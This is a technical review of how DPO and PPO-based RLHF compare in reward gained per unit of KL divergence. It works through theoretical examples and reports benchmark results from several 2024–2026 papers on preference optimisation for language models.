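The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single number, its reward, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time, and the data contain all three pairs equally often. The best-fitting rewards are then all equal, so PPO cannot improve its objective by moving away from the reference model. DPO fits the same formula, so it stays at the reference model too.

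Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, prove a general version that makes no assumption about where preferences come from. The policy that minimises a direct preference loss is the optimal policy for whichever reward minimises the matching reward-model loss. The theorem covers IPO and SLiC as well as DPO. So if preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model, both methods learn the same distorted reward, which can lower both frontiers without creating a gap between them.

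### Responses missing from the data

Gaps in the data are more likely to separate the methods, as Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show with an example of three responses. In a slightly modified version, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The data contain a single comparison, in which response 1 beat response 2. Response 3 is bad, but no annotator has seen it. If the policy gives responses 1 and 2 probabilities $a$ and $b$, the reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss is

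$$\log\!\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

This falls to zero as $b$ does, whatever happens to response 3. The table assumes true rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

| Policy | DPO loss | KL (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.47 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| (0.1, 0, 0.9) | 0 | 3.27 | −0.80 |

The last policy has the same DPO loss as the second, but its divergence is more than four times as large and its reward is lower than the reference model's.

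PPO's penalty does distinguish them, because the training program computes it on responses sampled from the current policy. Nine out of ten samples from the last policy would be response 3, which has a log-ratio of ln 45, or 3.81. At β = 0.1, the penalty lowers the reward for each of these samples by 0.38. A response that becomes common in the policy's output also becomes common in the samples used to compute the penalty, even if it never appeared in the preference data. DPO computes log-ratios only for responses 1 and 2.

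PPO can also favour response 3 despite the penalty, because the reward model has no data on that response either. If it scores response 3 higher than response 1 by 0.54, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives response 3 nine times as often. Xu and colleagues prove that the policies PPO can reach are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. But in their version of the example, the reference model gives response 3 a probability of exactly zero, so the penalty for using it is infinite. A language model gives every response some probability, so any policy that minimises the DPO loss is also PPO's optimum for some reward that fits the data equally well. The methods differ during training, because PPO scores response 3 and penalises any move towards it, while DPO changes its probability only as a side effect of updates on other responses.

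Those side effects depend on the network. If the policy had a separate adjustable score for each response, DPO's updates would raise the score of response 1, lower that of response 2 and leave that of response 3 unchanged. Training would then approach the good policy (1, 0, 0). In a real network, responses share parameters, so the updates can also change the score of response 3. Suppose each update raises it twice as much as the score of response 1. The probability of response 3 would rise from the start and eventually overtake that of response 1. Training would pass through (0.1, 0, 0.9) and approach a policy that always gives response 3, and the DPO loss would fall the whole time.

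Xu and colleagues observed such side effects in an experiment with a small network, eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave some responses missing from the data too high a reward, but PPO kept their probabilities low.

The same movement can be helpful. If response 3 in the example were the best of the three, shared parameters would have led DPO to a good answer that no annotator had seen. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses this to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. When the data contain only mediocre responses and the network generalises correctly, DPO should shift probability from both of them to something better.

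### How much coverage each method needs

Song and colleagues object that the example of Xu and colleagues allows the fitted reward to be wrong by any amount and assumes preferences so consistent that the true reward gap would have to be infinite. They use a measure of coverage to prove that DPO can fail without either assumption. For a set of policies, let $C$ be the largest value of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for any policy in the set and any response. DPO's guarantee requires a modest $C$ over all policies, a condition they call global coverage. RLHF's guarantee requires a modest $C$ only over policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

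In the three-response example, a policy that always gives response 3 makes it 50 times as likely as the reference model does, so the global $C$ is 50. A policy within 0.71 nats of the reference can give response 3 at most about 34 per cent of the time, so the local $C$ is about 17. The gap is far larger for a language model, because almost every possible text has a tiny probability. Song and colleagues also prove that a DPO policy can have infinite KL divergence when coverage is only partial, whereas RLHF controls the divergence directly. They acknowledge that even the local $C$ can grow exponentially with the KL budget, so a bound on KL does not by itself guarantee a good policy.

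They tested the explanation with HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation), which adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy. HyPO needs no reward model or new labels. On summarisation of Reddit posts, it had a higher GPT-4 win rate and a lower KL divergence than DPO. DPO therefore did not reach the best attainable trade-off between win rate and KL divergence on that task, and part of its shortfall came from the missing penalty.

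### What β controls in DPO

DPO has a coefficient β of its own, which might seem to do the work of the missing penalty. Tang and colleagues, in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, explain why it does so only indirectly. Let ρ be the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Near the reference model, where ρ is small, the DPO loss on a pair is approximately

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)\;\approx\;\log 2-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\rho+\frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\rho^2$$

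The middle term rewards the policy for favouring the preferred response. The last term is DPO's regularisation, which penalises large gaps in either direction. The KL divergence has a similar gradient:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\nabla\,\tfrac12\,h(y)^2\Big]$$

Here the sampled responses stay fixed while the gradient acts on the log-ratio $h$. For pairs of responses drawn from the policy, a penalty on $\tfrac12\rho^2$ has the same gradient up to a factor of two. Both forms of regularisation therefore shrink squared log-ratios, the KL penalty on the policy's own responses and DPO on the responses in the dataset.

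When the dataset resembles the policy's output, the two nearly coincide. Otherwise they can differ completely. In the three-response example, response 1 is 97 times as likely as response 2 under both the policy (0.97, 0.01, 0.02) and the policy (0.097, 0.001, 0.902). The two policies therefore have the same DPO loss at every β, but their divergences from the reference model are 0.62 and 3.27 nats.

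Tang and colleagues measured both the dataset penalty and the KL while training summarisation models with direct preference losses. The two rose together at large β, but at small β the dataset penalty grew quickly and predicted the KL poorly. Even in the range where they were well correlated, the KL ran from about 0.3 to 32 nats, while the dataset penalty ran from about 0.03 to 3. A small change in the dataset penalty, which DPO restrains, could thus accompany a change of many nats in the KL, the quantity that matters for efficiency.

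β still has an effect. In a second experiment, DPO runs with larger values stayed closer to the reference model, and runs at β = 0.01 easily drifted far from it. But each run also moved further as training went on, so a given β did not correspond to a given KL. The researchers compared six losses, including those of DPO, IPO and SLiC, and found similar trade-offs between KL and win rate once they pooled results over β. The shape of an offline loss seems to matter much less to efficiency than the choice of β and stopping point.

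### Labels that never conflict

Assuming that training fully minimises the loss is odd when each pair has only one label, as is common. A single label amounts to a preference of 100 per cent, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, as in the film-review experiment. The reward model has the same problem. If training did fully minimise the loss, both methods would again reach the same result, with policies that never give a rejected response, however large β is.

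In practice, training stops early in both methods. In PPO-based RLHF, this keeps the reward model's rewards finite, and PPO then balances them against a KL penalty. DPO has no second stage to limit its divergence from the reference policy. IPO limits this divergence with a squared loss, which is lowest at a log-ratio gap of 1/β nats in the notation of Tang and colleagues.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence has a hidden condition. Let δ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. For the optimal policy,

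$$\delta_{\pi^*}=\delta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, $\delta_{\pi^*}$ can be negative, meaning that the optimal policy also favours that response. Their theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this never happens in the data.

The "only if" does not hold under the usual ideal conditions. For example, with a reward gap of 1, β = 0.1 and a preferred response that is 15 nats less likely than the rejected one under the reference model, the optimal policy raises δ by 10 nats to −5. With unlimited labels, 73 per cent of which favour the better response, the DPO loss is also lowest when δ has risen by exactly 10 nats, so the methods agree even though the condition fails. The proof reaches the opposite conclusion because it treats every label on the pair as favouring the same response,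 in which case a larger gap would always lower the DPO loss. That step works equally well for pairs that satisfy the condition. An appendix to the paper also states that the algebra behind the DPO loss holds whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$.

The condition is better understood as a test of whether the shared optimum ranks each pair as the annotators did. Yang and colleagues found that it fails for 45.5 per cent of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This figure depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. The average reward term in the formula above was 0.20 nats, which implies an average reward gap of 0.02. If the rewards were true Bradley–Terry rewards, a gap of that size would mean that annotators choose the preferred response only 50.5 per cent of the time.

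Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that directly favours preferred responses. It helped most when they first made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. When they used 20 per cent of the data for this, CPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational ability, against 17.2 per cent for DPO. This shows that DPO can recover poorly from a bad starting point. However, the experiments did not test PPO or measure KL divergence, and CPO maximises a different objective, so its higher win rate may have come with more divergence.

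### Policies that cannot represent the optimum

A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so its policy class may not include $\pi^*$. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that in this case DPO can lower the expected reward, even with unlimited data and perfect minimisation of its loss.

DPO searches the implicit rewards that the policy class can express for the one closest to the true reward. Closeness means agreement on the predicted preferences, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If no exact match exists, these weights determine which errors remain.

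Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a uniform reference model. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2, the best one, less likely. Almost all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. The reward for response 1 is higher by 1, and DPO can reproduce that gap only by setting θ to 1/β. The table shows the result for β = 1. The RLHF row assumes that the reward model has learned the true rewards, which it can do from the few remaining comparisons if data are unlimited.

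| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0 |
| DPO, θ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 | 0.27 |
| RLHF, θ ≈ −1 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.42 | 0.27 |
| Best possible policy | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 2.58 | 0.27 |

At the same divergence, RLHF gains 0.42 and DPO loses 0.15. RLHF gains 0.16 less than the best possible policy because the policy class is limited. The reference model gives every response a probability of one third, so global coverage holds with $C=3$. DPO still fails, so global coverage is not sufficient for it to succeed, though it may be necessary.

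The failure requires lopsided data. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, DPO would set θ to about −0.43 and raise the average reward to 2.17. DPO's original recipe samples the pairs from the reference model. A uniform reference model would produce the three pairs equally often, so the recipe would avoid the reversal in this example. Many public datasets mix responses from several models, so training on them does not rule out such a reversal.

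The proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset during training. A penalty confines these numbers to the part of the reward that, to a first approximation, doesn't affect RLHF's best policy. In the example, they can shift the rewards of responses 1 and 2 by the same amount and can take any value for response 3. θ then only has to fit the difference between responses 1 and 2, which moves θ in the right direction. The supporting theory assumes a large β, which keeps the policy near the reference model.

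Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent before training, 27.1 per cent after DPO and 39.3 per cent after AuxDPO. They did not test PPO or report KL, so it is still unknown how much AuxDPO reduces the difference between DPO and RLHF in a real model.

### When theory favours each method

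A limited policy class hurts DPO, but RLHF has a similar weakness if the reward model is too limited. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared the two methods for simple models, in which rewards are linear in a set of features and policies are log-linear. Let $d_R$ and $d_P$ be the numbers of reward and policy parameters and $n$ the number of comparisons. Apart from a cost of regularisation that both methods share, the shortfall in true reward is of the order of

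$$\text{RLHF: }\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\qquad\qquad\text{DPO: }\frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

With 100 reward parameters, 400 policy parameters and β = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the error after 10,000 comparisons is 0.1 for RLHF and 0.4 for DPO. After a million comparisons, it is 0.01 for RLHF and 0.004 for DPO. RLHF does better with few comparisons if the reward is simpler than the policy, but DPO's error falls faster as comparisons are added.

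If the reward model cannot represent the true reward, RLHF has an additional error that more data cannot remove. DPO's corresponding error is proportional to β, so a developer can reduce it by lowering β. This gives DPO an advantage in final reward, but a smaller β also lets the policy diverge further from the reference policy. Nika and colleagues measure only the reward, so their result does not show which method performs better at equal KL.

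In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) measure performance by the reward minus β times the KL, which is closer to divergence efficiency. They assume exact optimisation and unlimited preference data sampled from the reference model, and distinguish four cases.

| | Policy class includes the optimum | Policy class too limited |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Equal | RLHF at least as good |
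| Reward model too limited | DPO at least as good | Either can win |

In the upper right case, RLHF finds the best policy in its class for the true objective. No other policy in that class can have a higher reward at the same or a lower KL, so RLHF is at least as efficient as DPO at every divergence its solutions reach. In the lower left case, DPO recovers $\pi^*$ and has the same guarantee relative to RLHF. When both classes are too limited but equally expressive, the two methods perform equally well. Online DPO can beat both in that case because it fits preferences on the current policy's responses, but it does not close the gap with RLHF when only the policy class is too limited.

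Shi and colleagues reproduced these patterns with GPT-2-large on a safety task, comparing RLHF with online DPO. RLHF did better when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, and online DPO did better when they trained only the last block and output layer of the reward model.

They expect the policy to be more limited than the reward model in practice, because a reward model only has to grade a finished response, while a policy has to choose the first token according to how well the possible continuations are likely to turn out, which depends on the reference model as well as the reward. They show that this can also make DPO need more data. If only $k$ out of $d$ features affect the reward, a reward model trained on $n$ samples can achieve an error of about $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the reward model's bound is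 about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants.

That proof covers responses of two tokens, and the better figure needs an estimator that is hard to compute. Their practical estimator has a guarantee of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound for DPO applies only once $n$ reaches about $d^2$, when this guarantee is weaker than $d/n$. The theory therefore doesn't establish an advantage for the practical version. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models ranked responses more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards, especially when data were scarce. Ackermann and colleagues found the opposite pattern in win rates, with DPO ahead of PPO when labels were scarce, so a more accurate reward model evidently doesn't guarantee a better policy once PPO optimises against it.

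Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's lead in the 2023 film-review experiment to a weak, briefly trained reward model. That could explain why ordinary PPO did worse than DPO, but not why PPO-GT did, since PPO-GT trained on the classifier's scores.

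## How much depends on the quality of the PPO baseline

In the 2023 film-review experiments, PPO optimised poorly even when it trained on the true reward, so DPO's lead may come from weak PPO runs rather than a limit of PPO itself. This is a stronger objection to the results of Wang and colleagues, who varied only the penalty coefficient, than to those of Rafailov and colleagues, who tuned PPO further.

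Only some mistakes in running PPO reduce its divergence efficiency. A badly chosen KL penalty coefficient β mostly moves the policy to a different point on the same frontier of reward against divergence. Noisy or misdirected updates lower the frontier, because they move the policy away from the reference model without raising the reward.

### What makes PPO hard to run well

PPO compares each outcome with the value function's prediction, so errors in the prediction can reverse an update. Suppose responses to a prompt earn 2.5 on average, one response earns 2, and the value function predicts 1. The response is below average, but its advantage is +1 instead of −0.5, so PPO makes it more likely. If the error is the same for all responses to the prompt, its effect averages out over many samples and it only adds noise. The error can cause a lasting bias when the implementation also substitutes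 predicted values for part of the actual reward, as many do to reduce noise.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, had trouble with the value function when they tried to speed up training by generating 512 responses at a time instead of 64. The program computed values for the whole batch at the start, so the values were out of date by the later gradient steps. The value function also learned too slowly to give reliable advantage estimates, and training became unstable. Recomputing the values before each step fixed the problem.

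Batch size matters because each update averages over sampled responses. Averaging over 512 responses instead of 64 cuts the variance of the gradient to an eighth. The random part of an update moves the policy in directions unrelated to reward, and for small changes KL grows with the square of the change. At a fixed step size, the divergence caused by noise should therefore also fall to about an eighth. This requires using more responses per gradient step, whereas Ivison and colleagues generated 512 at a time but still used 64 per step. Their gradients were no less noisy, and the responses were more out of date by the time they were used. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the average benchmark score fell from 61.7 to 61.1.

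Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch average from every advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Take a coding task where a program earns 10 if it passes all tests and 0 otherwise, and 5 per cent of programs pass. If the value function predicts 3 for every program, the advantages are 7 for a pass and −3 for a failure, so nearly every sample lowers the probability of the program the model wrote. After normalisation the advantages are 4.36 and −0.23, whatever constant the value function predicts. Normalisation also keeps the size of updates similar from batch to batch.

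Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the KL penalty coefficient β. Reward models differ in their output range, so a β that works with one may be far too weak or too strong with another. Large rewards are also harder for the value function to predict. Some implementations normalise rewards for these reasons, but Ivison and colleagues did not, and found their PPO runs robust to differences in reward scale.

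The best KL coefficient also depends on how accurate the reward model is. In the same experiments, overall performance fell sharply at small β with a 13-billion-parameter reward model but held up better with a 70-billion-parameter one. The best coefficient also depends on the test. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 were highest at the smallest β, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had dropped at that value.

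### PPO with better training

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of adding three changes to PPO one after another: normalising advantages, enlarging the batch from 64, and slowly updating the reference model with a moving average of the policy's weights. The dialogue task used Llama 2 7B and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and a separate reward model from OpenAssistant scored the responses. The coding tasks used Code Llama 34B on two sets of competitive programming problems, APPS and CodeContest, with rewards from test cases. The table gives the share of problems solved within 5 attempts on APPS and 1,000 on CodeContest.

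| | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

On code, basic PPO made the model worse and the changes more than doubled PPO's scores, so comparing DPO with basic PPO would have been badly misleading. On dialogue, basic PPO already scored within 0.012 of the final version and well above DPO's 0.611, so the changes explain little of PPO's lead.

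The moving reference model complicates any conclusion about divergence. The penalty limits only the policy's distance from the current reference, so the policy can end up 20 nats from its starting point without ever being more than 5 nats from the reference at the time. Some of the gain in the last row may have come from extra divergence.

Xu and colleagues then compared PPO with DPO and with iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples new responses from the model, labels them and trains again. For the safety comparison, they used Llama 2 7B and the SafeRLHF dataset. They measured helpfulness relative to Beaver, a model released with that dataset. The CodeContest figures are based on ten submissions chosen from 1,000 attempts.

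| | Fine-tuned model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness on the safety task | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory | 38.6% | | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContest | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO's advantage was largest on code, where DPO's output included many meaningless fragments. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, a difference that could be due to chance. PPO did not always improve on the fine-tuned model. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO solved 29.4 per cent of the introductory APPS problems, compared with 30.0 per cent for the fine-tuned model.

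The safety comparison is less favourable to PPO than it appears in the table. The table's DPO figures match a run on filtered data, which left out pairs whose two responses had the same safety label, while its PPO figures match a run on the unfiltered data. An appendix reports PPO on the filtered data, where its helpfulness was −8.04 and 94.9 per cent of its responses were safe. DPO was better on both measures, but it had the advantage of starting from a model fine-tuned on safe responses.

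The objection about weak baselines can also apply to DPO. Xu and colleagues fixed DPO's learning rate at 1e-6, searched over batch sizes, and ran a small test of β on two tasks. The runs of Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that this learning rate can be far too high for DPO, so better tuning might have narrowed its gap with PPO.

Xu and colleagues showed that well-trained PPO can outperform DPO, especially on code, but they did not report KL divergence, so their results do not establish which method gained more per nat.

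### Separating the algorithm from the data

Ivison and colleagues tuned DPO more fairly, testing three learning rates and three values of β in pilot experiments. They started from Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and averaged scores across 11 benchmarks in six categories, including factual knowledge, coding and safety. The fine-tuned model scored 56.8. The table shows how much each part of the training recipe mattered.

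| Change | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Worst to best of 14 preference datasets, with DPO | 51.5 | 61.0 |
| DPO to PPO, on the best dataset | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| 13-billion to 70-billion reward model, with PPO | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| Adding mathematics and coding prompts, with PPO | 62.8 | 62.4 |

The choice of dataset mattered about eight times as much as the choice of algorithm. A larger reward model improved best-of-16 much more than it improved PPO. On benchmarks that require long answers, best-of-16's gain over the fine-tuned model rose from 5.8 to 10.3 points. PPO evidently did not turn most of the improvement in the reward signal into a better policy. Targeted prompts helped on a narrow task, GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 46 to 62 per cent with prompts from its training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

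Ivison and colleagues ran both PPO and DPO on five datasets, and PPO scored higher on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points (0.7 on average). PPO's coding scores were 2.9 points higher and its truthfulness scores 2.5 points lower. Its average safety gain of 2.3 points came almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where DPO had made the model much less safe. On the other four, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

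Ivison and colleagues also did not report KL, and it cannot be inferred from benchmark scores. They found, for example, that PPO-trained models were far more likely to reason step by step on mathematics problems. How much this change adds to the KL depends on how often the fine-tuned model already reasoned this way before PPO training.

### Frontiers from 2025 and 2026

A few later papers plot reward against KL for reinforcement learning methods. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) shows very similar frontiers for PPO and a related algorithm, but its plot does not include DPO.

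*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) introduces dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR). DAR samples responses from the current policy and fine-tunes on them, giving more weight to those with high rewards. It penalises divergence from both the reference model and the current policy. The researchers trained Qwen2-7B on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, and varied β to trace a frontier for each online method. DAR's frontier was above those of the other reinforcement learning methods on all three tasks. On helpfulness, standard PPO's frontier was also below those of two versions of PPO with both penalties, and the gap widened as KL grew.

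DAR's lead is hard to interpret because the horizontal axis of its plot gives divergence from the reference model only a tenth of the weight. A policy 20 nats from the reference model and very close to its own previous version would appear at about 2 nats. The PPO variants allow a closer comparison, but besides having a different penalty, they used three times the learning rate of standard PPO and made one pass over each batch instead of four. The researchers also say that PPO was sensitive to its settings and uncompetitive in their preliminary runs. Its value function had only 1.5 billion parameters, while the policy had 7 billion. A weak baseline therefore partly explains PPO's low position here too.

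The paper gives win rates for offline DPO but no frontier. DPO averaged 75.5 per cent across the three tasks, compared with 78.8 for PPO and 85.2 for GRPO. DPO therefore trails RLHF by about 3 points if PPO represents RLHF, and by about 10 if GRPO does.

The most direct recent test is *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, which compared offline DPO with GRPO on the Helpful and Harmless data and plotted win rate against KL. At low KL, before its win rate began to fall, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at comparable divergence. GRPO has no value function, so a bad one can't explain this result. The experiment also used human preference labels and a 7-billion-parameter model, so DPO's lead at low KL is not peculiar to film reviews and GPT-2.

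He and colleagues suggest that DPO benefits from learning directly from human labels, while GRPO relies on a reward model that makes mistakes. This is plausible for their experiment, but it can't explain the 2023 result for PPO trained on the true reward, where poor optimisation remains the likelier cause.

The ranking may also depend on the judge. The table shows final results from the same paper, with standard deviations over three seeds for dialogue. GPT-5.2 judged the win rates, which are all against the fine-tuned model. Skywork is a separate reward model. The AlpacaEval 2 column is for models trained on UltraFeedback.

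| | Dialogue win rate | Dialogue score from Skywork | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% ± 0.5 | 6.6 ± 0.3 | 69.1% |
| PPO | 80.9% ± 3.0 | 7.8 ± 1.5 | 72.5% |
| GRPO | 81.6% ± 1.9 | 8.2 ± 0.6 | 74.2% |

DPO has the highest win rate on dialogue but the lowest Skywork score. A frontier drawn with Skywork scores might therefore show a smaller early lead for DPO, or none.

This evidence and the mixed results of Monteiro Paes and colleagues at larger budgets weaken the objection without removing it. DPO has now led a newer reinforcement learning method at small divergences. But no one seems to have compared DPO's frontier with that of a PPO baseline that has all the improvements Xu and colleagues found, so the size of any lead over well-run PPO is unknown.

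### Cost and stability

DPO's defenders can reply that most developers have little use for a frontier that only expert tuning can reach. Ivison and colleagues needed 3 days to train a 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO on 256 TPUv3 chips, plus about 10 hours for the reward model. DPO took 9 hours on the same dataset, using either 128 or 256 chips. With the compute used for one PPO run, a developer could try at least eight DPO settings.

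Generating responses took more than 95 per cent of PPO's training time, so removing the value function saves fairly little time. In the DAR experiments, PPO took 14.1 minutes per batch on two GPUs and GRPO, which has no value function, took 12.9, though PPO's value function was unusually small.

PPO and DPO differ less in memory use than in training time. A common estimate is 16 bytes for each trained parameter, which covers weights, gradients and optimiser state, and 2 bytes for each frozen parameter. With 13 billion parameters per model, PPO needs about 468 gigabytes for its two trained and two frozen models, and DPO needs about 234 gigabytes for its one trained and one frozen model. These figures exclude the memory used to process text.

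DPO can also be more predictable than PPO. In experiments by He and colleagues, its dialogue win rate varied about a sixth as much between seeds as PPO's did, and Ivison and colleagues saw PPO training collapse completely in some runs longer than one epoch. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) attributes DPO's lower training noise to its loss, which can be computed exactly from a pair of responses, whereas PPO and GRPO rely on noisy estimates of reward. But DPO's failure on CodeContest shows that an exactly computable loss does not always produce a stable model.

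Developers of open models have often chosen DPO, which takes less compute than PPO. Ivison and colleagues list Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Mixtral-Instruct among the strong models trained with DPO by 2024, and according to Lambert, the more recent Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 also used it.

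## Offline data and on-policy sampling at equal KL

PPO differs from DPO in both its loss and the source of its training responses. In a 2024 Google DeepMind study, Tang and colleagues kept the loss fixed and changed only the source of the responses. On four datasets, policies trained on their own fresh responses generally had higher win rates at the same KL divergence than policies trained on stored responses. The study did not include PPO, so it provides no evidence about PPO's loss.

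### One loss, two sources of responses

The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO. With $h(y)$ again standing for the log-ratio of a response, the loss on a pair is

$$\Big(h(y_w)-h(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

It is lowest when the log-ratio of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one by 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 0.5 nats at β = 1. (The main text of the paper prints the target as β/2, but the appendix implies 1/(2β).)

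Offline training used the responses in the original datasets. In online training, the current policy generated two new responses to each prompt, a preference model labelled one as better, and the policy took a gradient step on that pair. Both relied on the gold model's labels for the original pairs. The offline policies trained on these labels directly, while the online policies trained on labels from a proxy preference model, which had itself been trained on the gold labels. Online training therefore had no extra information about the gold model's preferences, and the labels on its new pairs were less accurate than the gold labels.

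The four datasets contained summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. Tang and colleagues made the reference model by fine-tuning on both responses of every pair in these datasets, so that its output would resemble the offline data. An online run took 4,000 steps with 32 new pairs per step, or about 128,000 pairs in total.

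Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, even though Tang and colleagues swept settings only for the offline method. The lead was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two. They call the overall gap statistically significant, but they present the curves as plots without giving its size.

The experiment used IPO rather than PPO because PPO's loss is designed for on-policy samples and has no obvious offline version. IPO also avoided the difficulties of training a value function. The experiment therefore shows that a pairwise loss works better with fresh responses than with stored ones. PPO uses fresh responses too, but its updates contain noise that online IPO avoids, so PPO could still be less efficient than offline DPO.

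### What could explain the gap

Variety alone doesn't explain the gap, although an online policy keeps changing and its responses may therefore cover more ground than a fixed dataset. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. In the original order, the pairs reproduced the online run almost perfectly, with training statistics that agreed to about 0.1 per cent for most of the run. In random order, they gave results little better than the ordinary offline data did, across several learning rates and values of β. The order matters because it presents each pair when the policy is likely to write those responses. A little shuffling did no harm, so the responses don't have to come from the very latest policy.

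Chatbot Arena was an exception, with the shuffled pairs coming much closer to the online result. Having the right responses may therefore be nearly enough on that dataset, but collecting the pairs still requires running online training first.

Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training does worse because weaker models wrote the responses. They sampled new pairs from the finished online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labelled them with the gold model. Offline training on these better responses for 20,000 steps produced a policy only slightly better than the reference model.

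They regard this as a failure of the theory behind IPO. If the data cover every response, the policy that minimises the loss is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{P(y)/\beta}$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response from the policy that wrote the data. Tang and colleagues expected the result to improve on that policy. The formula does not guarantee this, because it only reweights what the reference model would write. At β = 0.1, it can favour one response over another by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the finished online policy writes responses that the reference model almost never would, even the exact optimum could be much worse than that policy.

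They also considered whether offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad. A policy can act as a classifier by predicting that the response with the higher log-ratio is the better one. Offline policies classified 60 to 70 per cent of the pairs in the preference data correctly, against roughly 70 to 90 per cent for proxy preference models of the same size. The online policies wrote better responses despite scoring below 50 per cent on the same pairs, and among the offline runs, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. No policy could classify its own responses significantly better than chance. The optimal policy would do so perfectly if the gold model's preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, so the online policies were evidently far from optimal too.

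### Where the lost probability goes

The preferred responses in the dataset became less likely under the offline policies, but the rejected ones lost even more probability, so the policies became better classifiers. The preferred responses also lost probability in the online runs, but less. The lost probability goes to responses outside the data, which adds to the divergence whether or not those responses are good.

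This fall in probability is common but not inevitable. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) also found that DPO lowered the probability of both responses when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs of its own responses. But when they trained Mistral 7B on the UltraFeedback dataset, the preferred responses became more likely. They suggest that the larger model could separate the two responses in each pair more easily because the responses often came from models of very different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

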